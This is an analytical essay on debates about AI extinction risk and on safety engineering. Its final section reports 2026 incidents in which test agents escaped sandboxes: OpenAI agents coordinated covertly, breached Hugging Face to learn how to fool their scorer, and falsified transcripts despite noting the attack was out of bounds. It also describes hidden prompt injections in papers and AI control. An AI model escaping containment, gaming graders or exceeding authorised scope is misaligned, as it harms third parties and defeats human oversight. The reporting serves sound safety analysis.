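If LeCun is right, that mainly changes when the danger might arrive. Coxon's warning about 2030 depends on present methods, or something close to them, working very soon. Carlsmith's argument covered the period to 2070 and did not depend on any particular method. A new method might even be easier to align, but nobody can check that before it exists.

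### A route to killing everyone

In a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo, Gary Marcus says that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he also calls Coxon's post a "disconcerting (and plausible)" first-hand view of the thinking at two leading companies.

Marcus also objects that most people in AI who expect doom know very little about the fields they imagine it will come from. A researcher who trains language models may never have studied virology or power grids, and this matters because killing everyone is much harder than causing a catastrophe. A disease that killed 99% of people would still leave about 80 million alive. Talking Points Memo offers a more modest scenario, in which a rogue AI takes over the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks the operators out. That would be terrible, but people would probably get the grid back.

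*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, by hunting and over-consuming it, or by changing its environment, and that none of these fits current AI. People supply AI with electricity and chips, so an intelligent system would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation were all automated, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software.

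Sceptics also deny that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. During the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to destroy three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example undermines one bad argument for extinction risk, but it also shows that something with no hostile intent can wipe out a species, which is what many people fear from AI.

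When sceptics ask exactly how an AI would cause human extinction, a common reply is that an amateur who plays a grandmaster can predict defeat without predicting the moves. That is a fair answer to the question of method. But chess players know from long experience that grandmasters win, and both sides play by the same rules on the same board. Nobody has comparable experience of a contest between humanity and an AI that depends on human power stations. The analogy therefore shows that extinction cannot be ruled out just because nobody can describe how it would happen, but it does not show that a way exists.

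A second reply is that specialists have found individual steps towards catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Urbina and colleagues, who used an AI system for designing medicines to design thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known one. This is an example of people misusing AI, and designing a molecule is a long way from making it and spreading it around the world. But it does show that expertise in a dangerous field can increase concern as well as reduce it.

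Marcus's point about expertise therefore applies to only part of the argument. The people who train AI are well placed to judge whether training gives models the intended aims, but not how many people would survive an engineered epidemic. The press often ignores this difference. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Prospect, has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

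The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan goes further than Marcus. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, he calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" popularised by films and compares it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. The comparison is weak because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building AI, and no similar effort is making an alien landing more likely. Science fiction can also make an idea familiar whether or not it is true.

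### Chances to intervene

Even if a dangerous machine is possible, people would still have to build it, give it power and leave it running, and perhaps they could stop at any of these points. In his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one".

Swoboda and colleagues, a group of seven mostly academic authors, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

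1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after people have passed several checkpoints. They must build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to step in.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making suitable decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence would fail, because such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Their argument depends heavily on defining superintelligence as far exceeding people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning, and then inferring that it would win. The later checkpoints would offer much more protection against a system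 that outdid people only at programming and research.

Their case about the first checkpoint is stronger. To stop in time, people must recognise that the next system is dangerous and then agree not to build it. Models have surprised their makers with new abilities, and tools for looking inside them can mislead. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, proposed a six-month pause, but no leading company joined it. The 2026 pauses in testing fit the argument better, but they came only after agents had broken out.

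The argument is also less reassuring than people think. It shows at most that people could prevent a catastrophe, whereas the extinction warning is about whether they will. People who see the danger and are able to stop may still not do so if they are racing each other.

The Argument from Human Frailty holds that AI is dangerous because people are careless, greedy or malicious. If every AI catastrophe requires human weakness, then guarding against that weakness will also guard against extinction. Societies already have good reasons to guard against carelessness and malice, so they need to spend little on scenarios about superintelligence.

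Swoboda and colleagues find two faults in the argument that AI disasters always involve human weakness, so people should guard against that weakness and ignore superintelligence. First, several research teams could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their work. A defender can call the combining careless, but if every bad outcome counts as human weakness, the claim becomes true of all technology and therefore uninformative. Second, a society can guard against human weakness and study superintelligence at the same time, and it may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter most.

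They add that people may be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt elaborate plans for controlling superintelligence, since the same people would have to carry them out. The argument still has some practical value, because many precautions against careless testing are worth taking whatever one believes about extinction.

### Whether anyone can test the claim

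The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects that nobody can test the claim that AI will kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, add that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for a critic to answer. One reader replied that the three writers were refusing to consider anything but empirical evidence.

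People reasonably plan for events they have never observed, including nuclear war, and reasoning from incentives and mechanisms can be good evidence. But such reasoning is usually better when the reasoner says what would count against it, and Truong and colleagues' podcast study suggests that speakers often don't. They found that forecasts about extinction almost always rested on causal claims and definitions that the speaker never stated.

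Researchers can test some of the premises by measuring whether larger models resist correction more often, whether training removes the tendency, and whether models behave differently when they detect a test. But the results provide no evidence either way if people take bad behaviour as proof that a model is misaligned and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding its misalignment. To avoid this, someone who is worried has to say in advance what would reassure them, for example good behaviour combined with a reliable reading of the model's internal goals.

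Waiting to see whether humanity survives is a poor test of a modest extinction estimate. If someone thinks a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and a 0.1% chance are equally likely to be the right estimate, surviving the decade should lower their confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to about 47%. If the higher estimate were 90% instead, their confidence in it would fall from 50% to about 9%. Surviving the decade doesn't test MIRI's very high estimate, which depends on somebody building superintelligence, because that may not happen within ten years.

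LeCun's forecast that guardrails will improve as fast as needed is as untested as the forecast of extinction. Neither side can test its forecast safely, and this is equally a reason for both to limit their confidence.

### What the warnings might cost

Some critics think acting on the warnings would lead to deaths. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* invites readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and see which sounds more plausible. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help develop vaccines quickly, or even a universal vaccine. It might reduce the danger from asteroids, climate change and supply-chain collapse.

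Losing the benefits of AI is a serious consideration for anyone who wants to ban advanced AI outright. But it doesn't lower the chance that an AI escapes control, and a society could often have the benefits without the most dangerous systems, since a tool that designs vaccines doesn't need to run an economy or plan for itself. A delay would also be a smaller loss than extinction, because the benefits could still come later.

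Sceptics more commonly complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. This complaint became a dispute between camps after the 2023 pause letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an emerging identity conflict between people who worry about existing harms and people who worry about future ones.

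Richards and colleagues argue that attention, money and legislative time are finite, so making extinction a global priority must take them away from something else, though they don't ask for extinction research to stop. They compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is, and point out that governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable. The comparison works against anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but Hubinger's estimate is over 10%, so it doesn't apply to him unless a critic shows that the estimate is far too high.

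Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the Distraction Argument as two claims, that talk of extinction has four effects and that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. They doubt both claims and respond to each alleged effect separately.

| Alleged effect of talk about extinction | Swoboda and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and probably some of the fear as well |
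| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives have long had such influence in other industries, usually while playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also react to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator in 2024 |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

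The seven reject the second step because concern about one risk can raise concern about others, though they concede that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group is not wholly detached from the dispute. Most of their answers are also single examples, and one governor's decisions are weak evidence about legislatures in general.

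In 2023 the blogger Erich Grunewald examined whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, using search trends, policy and the funding of AI ethics organisations. He found that interest in present harms had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. This counts against a large distraction effect, but it can't show how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

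Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. People were already more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms.

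This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't crowd other worries out of people's minds, at least in the short term. Parliaments may be different, because a committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on surveillance. Some measures to prevent extinction may also conflict directly with efforts to address other harms. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly, which could help keep a dangerous system from spreading but may make it harder to inspect companies' models or prevent monopolies.

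## The charge that AI safety ignores established security and safety engineering

Booth (2026) reports in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* that security specialists and AI safety researchers are clashing over how to keep powerful AI under control and who decides whether it is safe. Some safety engineers also complain that AI companies have chosen how much risk to run without asking the public. Both complaints are about method, and a person can make either without taking a view on extinction.

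### What the older disciplines require

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. The internet security specialist Eric Rescorla drew one up for AI in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (July 2026). It lists the parties that can make an AI product misbehave: the company that runs the model, the sources of its training data, its customers, whoever wrote the documents those customers give it, and the outside systems it contacts.

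Suppose an office uses an AI agent to book meetings. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the two permissions it needs, to see when people are free and to send invitations. It can't read anyone's email or spend money. Isolation means running it on a machine with no connection to the payroll system. The office also logs what the agent does and reports serious failures so that others can fix the same weakness.

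According to Rescorla, such limits might have helped a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment and whose agent tried to delete all her messages. If the agent had been allowed to read messages but not delete them, the attempt would have failed, whether it was caused by a vague instruction, a hidden attack or a bad goal learned in training.

These limits work because a model does not act on the world directly. It produces specially formatted text to request a tool, and an ordinary program reads that text and runs the tool. If the program blocks the deletion of messages, the model can't delete them unless it exploits a flaw in the program.

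People who build a system are often poor judges of it, so practitioners in both disciplines also want independent assurance. In 2011, American regulators told banks to have their financial models challenged by informed people who had not built them.

Safety engineers also need a number for how often a reactor or an aircraft may kill people.

### A limit on deaths and a limit on abilities

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, pioneered the use of such figures. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that he recommended limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk people already accept in ordinary life.

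An engineer can turn this limit into a requirement for a single part. Suppose a reactor develops a dangerous fault once every twenty years on average, and the fault would kill the nearest neighbour unless an emergency valve closed. Without the valve, the neighbour's risk would be about 5% a year. Starr's limit is 0.01%, which is 500 times lower, so the valve can fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. Engineers would class the valve at Safety Integrity Level 2, the second lowest of four levels, which covers failure rates between 0.1% and 1%. Tests and failure records can show whether a valve is that reliable.

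AI companies state their thresholds differently. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes policies in which a company names a dangerous ability and commits to stronger security or safety measures once a model has it. Chris Painter is policy director at METR, which helps develop such thresholds. A simplified commitment might be that if a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, the company will protect the model against well-resourced thieves. It would specify when to add protection, but not how often the protection may fail or how many deaths would be tolerable if it did.

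A capability threshold is therefore a way to detect danger, like a smoke alarm, rather than a standard for safe construction, like a building code. AI could have both, and the engineers complain that it has only thresholds.

Starr's limit is strict when applied to AI extinction. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade is slightly more than 1% a year, about a hundred times Starr's upper limit. Even if a critic put the chance at 0.1% over the decade, the risk would be at the limit. Risk analysts also consider separately how likely a single event is to kill many people, and extinction is the worst such event possible.

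A safety engineer would not accept Hubinger's figure or the critic's as evidence, though, because neither comes from failure records or from the analysis of a particular system. Safety engineering therefore doesn't support the 10% estimate, but it also doesn't allow a company to assume that a risk is low because there is no number for it.

### The argument that AI safety borrowed the words

Heidy Khlaaf and her colleague Sarah Myers West at the AI Now Institute write mainly about military and national-security uses of AI. Their argument begins with who decides how much risk is acceptable. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk, while elected representatives, regulators and the public decide how much of it to accept, because that decision depends on values. For example, many people think it is worse for one person to lose a year to injury than for 365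 people to lose a day each, although the total is the same. Starr regarded a society that leaves such decisions to technical experts as autocratic.

Governments have not agreed on limits of this kind for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own preferences, and have justified them by citing a supposed arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks. They also accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", which is taking terms from safety engineering and security and changing what they mean.

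| Term | Established meaning | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or important assets | Aligning a model with human aims, or limiting the spread of dangerous abilities |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting | A way to set a target, or support for a broad claim that a model won't cause catastrophe |
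| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests how well an organisation detects intruders and responds | Probing a model for harmful answers and then adjusting its safeguards |

The change to safety cases matters most. A safety case should show that a system meets a limit somebody has already set. Google DeepMind's framework instead bases a robustness target on a safety case, so the company sets the standard its own system has to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West make a related objection to Anthropic's policy and other proposals, which aim to show that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe". Without a definition of catastrophe or an acceptable probability, nobody can say what evidence would be enough.

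The complaint about red-teaming is weaker, since words often change meaning as they move between fields, but the change matters if it misleads a buyer. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials who approve military systems will hear established terms and assume that the established tests were done. They describe Task Force Lima, a US defence department group that was supposed to produce a way of evaluating language models. It tested general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid" experimentation. They also criticise the Israeli army for relying on AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. These are serious examples of weak testing, but they don't show that the borrowed vocabulary caused it.

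Khlaaf and Myers West also blame talk of alignment for making safety sound optional. In a 2025 speech, JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building, beginning with reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineering makes power plants reliable.

Khlaaf and Myers West's account fits some targets better than others. In January 2025 Amodei co-wrote a newspaper article about keeping America's advantage in AI, which is the kind of reasoning they have in mind. But MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so it can't fairly be accused of lowering standards to speed up adoption. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise the AI industry's lobbying power, but they don't claim that anyone coordinates extinction warnings or that the people who issue them form a closed group.

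As a remedy, they want public bodies to decide how many deaths and what hazards society will accept from particular uses of AI, and they admit this can take years or decades. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, the companies could build several generations of models before anyone agrees on a limit. That is a reason to start deciding early or to slow development, but it doesn't justify letting the companies set the limits.

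### Treating the model as hostile

Rescorla is calmer in his report and accuses nobody of misusing words. He notes that specialists usually use "AI safety" for cases where a system misbehaves without being attacked, and "AI security" for cases where someone gives it malicious input. He thinks both problems arise because even a model's designers can't reliably predict what it will do with a new input.

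A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it has to process as one stream of text, and may mistake text in a document for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in documents. In 2025 a researcher found 18 scientific papers containing hidden instructions, some of which told any AI reviewer to give a positive review. Nobody knows how to prevent such attacks reliably.

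Rescorla advises treating the model as "maximally malicious" and asking what damage it could do with its tools. Researchers in AI control already do something close to this, so the charge of neglect doesn't apply to that part of AI safety.

Taking away an agent's tools can stop it from sending out private email, but it can't prevent a biased review, because the harm is in the words. A hostile model that could only give advice might still mislead the people who trusted it. Each permission that makes an agent more useful also makes it more dangerous. Carlsmith expects competition to push companies towards more useful agents despite the danger, and Rescorla offers no commercial reason for them to resist.

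An AI agent that controls something real may do the wrong thing with it. Rescorla calls stories in which a superintelligence takes over the world or turns everything into paperclips "extreme versions" of this ordinary risk. A sceptic can take this to mean that familiar precautions will work, and someone who fears extinction can reply that an unsolved problem is about to get much bigger. Rescorla doesn't say how likely the extreme versions are. He thinks abandoning AI would be a mistake, and that agents will need years of work before they are acceptably safe and secure.

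### Old attacks that look new

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, instead criticizes security vendors who say that AI lets criminals attack at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He makes this criticism in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, published in September 2026.

Fast automatic attacks are not new. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Hutchins also cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. That average had been falling since before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the whole trend.

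He thinks news coverage distorts people's picture of ordinary threats, because it reports any attack that involves AI but not a successful phishing email. The security press spent weeks on PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that no criminal had used.

The distortion matters if it changes what organisations buy. If an intruder needs 29 minutes to spread, and a company takes 30 minutes to shut the intruder out after its security team raises the alarm, an AI tool that raises the alarm instantly won't prevent the spread. Hutchins would rather see different administrator passwords on different machines, networks divided so that most computers can't connect to each other, and accounts with only the privileges they need.

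Hutchins also uses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute to question how good AI attackers are. The institute had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers instead.

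This is good evidence that most criminals had little reason to switch to AI, but weaker evidence about what AI can do. The test covered only one model, which newer ones soon overtook, and its success rate was still rising when it reached its computing budget. The price comparison also assumes a criminal choosing the cheapest tool, which wasn't the case in July, when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face without any criminal having chosen them.

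Hutchins tells readers to ignore "the noise coming out of AI labs and marketing departments" and promises to warn them himself if major AI attacks arrive. He objects to how companies sell products, and makes no claim about the motives of AI safety researchers or the chance of extinction.

### Whether the old methods fit

The main technical reply to the engineers is that their methods assume a specified system. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, engineers go through a machine part by part, ask how each could fail, such as a pump stopping or a valve sticking, and trace the consequences. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and no designer assigned a function to any of them, so engineers have no comparable list of parts to work through.

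Khlaaf and Myers West accept that AI has an unmanageable number of ways to fail, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never a "generic" vehicle for land, sea and air. Khlaaf and Myers West think evaluators can likewise assess a tool that sorts hospital patients, but not a general-purpose model in the abstract. If nobody can produce evidence that a model is safe for a dangerous use, they think the developer shouldn't deploy it there.

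That works well for products with a narrow purpose. It helps less with the fear that a model will become dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it. But a company's own test system is a particular system in a known setting. The company can list what the machines can reach, who is watching them and what happens if a barrier fails, even if it can't list everything the model might try. The difficulty of predicting AI is therefore no excuse for giving a test machine an open connection to the internet.

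Some security specialists doubt that their own methods are enough. They developed those methods against human attackers, who, unlike AI agents, have to sleep. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) quotes Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne, who thinks that 10,000 coordinated agents will eventually find a way through. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits, another security company, says that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents and that better security may be the more attainable place to start. But he admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work and declines to predict the future.

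Narayanan and Kapoor find cybersecurity weak on catastrophic risk, but they don't conclude that AI safety should take over. In Normal Tech, they object to recasting engineered diseases as an AI safety problem for alignment to solve, because they see AI as making existing risks worse.

AI companies have adopted some established security practices. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for the numbers that make up its most capable models, including a rule that two people must authorise access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These measures mainly guard against theft, and a company also needs barriers that stop a model from escaping on its own. In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, among them Anthropic, HackerOne and Trail of Bits, signed a letter released by OpenAI that called for collective action on cyberdefence, though signing a letter is much easier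 than running a secure test.

Some people in AI safety argue that finding more best practices is not the bottleneck. *Best practices already exist*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, includes this argument and a complaint that AI companies have the time or appetite to do very few things. If they are right, the charge of ignorance is aimed at the wrong people, because the researchers may know what a secure company would do but be unable to make their employers do it.

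### Demanding an exploit or presuming a flaw

AI safety writers have for years borrowed mostly a way of thinking from computer security. The security expert Bruce Schneier described this "security mindset" in 2008 with the example of a toy ant farm, which came with a card that the buyer mailed in to receive live ants. Schneier saw that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card, while most people would see only a convenient service.

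Yudkowsky applied the security mindset to AI in a 2017 dialogue, distinguishing it from "ordinary paranoia", which guards against the attacks a designer happens to imagine. A paranoid designer might encrypt a file of passwords. A designer with the security mindset stores only scrambled versions that are hard to reverse, so a thief who gets the file still doesn't have the passwords. Yudkowsky wanted AI designs to be safe for similarly simple reasons, instead of relying on the designers to think of everything.

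People can adopt this attitude without adopting the routine practices of security work. Someone can be very good at imagining how a superintelligence would escape and still leave a test machine connected to the internet. The attitude is also only part of how security people think. They expect evidence, and the polite form of their slogan for colleagues who announce flaws without it is "proof of concept or get out". A working exploit shows that a flaw is real and how much effort it takes to use. When researchers revealed the processor flaw Meltdown in 2018, they demonstrated a program stealing passwords from another program's memory, which made the problem hard to dismiss.

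But security people don't always wait for an exploit. In notices about its Firefox browser, Mozilla often lists bugs that corrupted memory and says it presumes someone could exploit some of them with enough effort. Cryptographers held a conference on defending against quantum computers in 2006, when the best-known demonstration of the code-breaking method they feared had only factored 15 into 3 and 5. They had a mathematical argument that a large enough machine would break common codes, and they knew that replacing those codes would take many years.

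The appropriate habit depends on what a person is claiming. Soares's story about tiny machines in every bloodstream describes a specific attack, and a critic can fairly ask him to show that some part of it works. LeCun's forecast that guardrails will improve as fast as needed is closer to a programmer's promise that the next version will have no serious security flaws, which a security engineer would doubt even without being able to identify a flaw.

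It is reasonable to presume that software has hidden flaws, because programmers have so often declared their work secure and been wrong. There is no comparable record for superhuman AI. Some AI agents have pursued targets nobody had set, but a critic can say that smaller failures like these show flaws in today's systems and little about their successors. People also remember a warning that came true and tend to forget the dozens that didn't, so a field that rewards warnings will probably accumulate too many. However, the risk of extinction can't be fully demonstrated in time to persuade anyone.

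In *Secure What Is Already Here*, the forensics specialist Rob T. Lee (2026) proposes testing people's sincerity by asking who is cashing out their retirement savings. He takes the lack of volunteers to mean that people believe in a better future than they admit. The test proves little against Hubinger's estimate, because someone who sees a 10% chance of dying within a decade still expects a 90% chance of needing a pension. Lee also complained that a Senate briefing on AI's dangers included nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response, but he thinks the doom scenarios deserve an investigation.

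Security practice separates the existence of a flaw from its severity. Nearly every large program contains undiscovered flaws, and most of them never do much harm. This record makes it easy to defend the presumption that advanced AI will have hidden faults. The claim that one of those faults would kill everyone also needs the premises about AI gaining power and resisting correction, and no case in the history of computer security could confirm them.

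## The 2026 test break-ins: poor security or misaligned models

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, giving security specialists and alignment researchers a real case to argue about. Each group saw the break-in as the kind of failure it had been warning about.

The two fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report after outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had checked its main findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied how the agents had reasoned and worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI control. They took no payment from OpenAI but agreed with it to leave out some questions, including how good its safeguards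 were. Most of what outsiders know about the security failure comes from OpenAI itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent is told to use a specific flaw in a real program, and no other, to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

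Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that the named flaw is useless against 30% to 40% of the target programs, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist with long tasks and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

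Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a shared internal system, where other agents found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had also reached the internet by that date. A few of the agents on the message board coordinated the work and gave the others assignments.

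Early on 11 July an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of others left their own projects to join, and about 700 took part in total. They ran code inside the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

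Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm on 19 July, when agents were attacking its infrastructure. On 20 July its staff found credentials that matched those Hugging Face had lost, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.

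### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues reached a stranger conclusion.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer as a reason, and 89 gave solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model sorted the agents' reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

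OpenAI's scorer did not read those records. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack on Hugging Face was pointless even as a way of cheating.

The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope. It also noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and it carried on. Ethical objections rarely changed the agents' behaviour. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher and ask for access, because that would mean manipulating a real person. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

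Some news reports made the agents sound more cunning than the evidence does. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* described the attack as the first in which AI escaped human control and "schemed to conceal its actions". Agents did falsify parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. All the falsifications they found were small tests, and the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. However, the reviewers might have missed larger falsifications, since successful ones would be hard to see.

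Their findings have other weak points. The three had six days at OpenAI to go through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they admit they can't rule out that it misled them. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the activity. The dates, the number of agents and the existence of the message board are well supported, but the counts of motives are much less certain.

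### Break-ins through an open connection

Other companies soon reported their own incidents. According to Infocom, a Greek technology news site, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had breached real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the breached companies learned of the breach from Anthropic.

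Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves, because a model can attack an outside company only when it can reach one.

In August Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company's systems after a similar error. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that the same contractor, Irregular, was testing both companies' models. dpa-AFX lists Google among the companies that reported autonomous hacking but doesn't describe what happened. Infocom says Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a test environment's limits and copied answers from a code-sharing site. In security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents created fake online personas to approach real people and companies, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*.

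The open-connection cases may differ from the Hugging Face attack in what the models had reason to think they were doing. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which players attack targets set up by the organisers. Suppose the organisers tell a model that everything it can reach is simulated, but forget to close the connection to the outside world. If the model attacks a real company because it takes the company for a target, it has followed its instructions, and the error lies in what the organisers told it.

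The Hugging Face agents have no such excuse, because their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program and they noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. For the other models, the excuse depends on what information they had. A model that saw clear signs that its target was a real company and attacked anyway would be closer to the OpenAI case. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that one model tried to access money without permission, which is harder to explain as confusion about its surroundings.

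### The security reading

Many security specialists think the companies neglected basic precautions. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told TechRadar that Meta's model did not need to be clever to break into another company. He compared giving such a model internet access to leaving the door open and being surprised when the cat walks out. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, said AI agents will almost certainly go rogue when controls are too weak, and that the company operating them will probably be liable for the damage.

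Neither of them relies on the model behaving well. Kolochenko calls powerful language models unpredictable by design and virtually uncontrollable. In his view, this makes barriers more important and gives operators who know this less excuse for not having them.

Goller also thought it suspicious that several companies had found the same problem at about the same time. He said that either it was a stunt or they weren't paying attention. A simpler explanation, at least for Anthropic and Meta, is that they shared a contractor. Once one customer finds a gap in a contractor's test environment, the others have reason to look for it in theirs.

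OpenAI's case fits the open-door comparison less well. OpenAI had put barriers between its agents and the internet, and the agents got through by exploiting previously unreported flaws in supporting software. A company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, but it can put a second, independent barrier behind the first, and OpenAI now says that no single control should be trusted to hold. It had also let many research programs share one login to an internal service, which goes against the principle of least privilege.

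OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings is the best evidence of poor security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's report gives the sequence:

- In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
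- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
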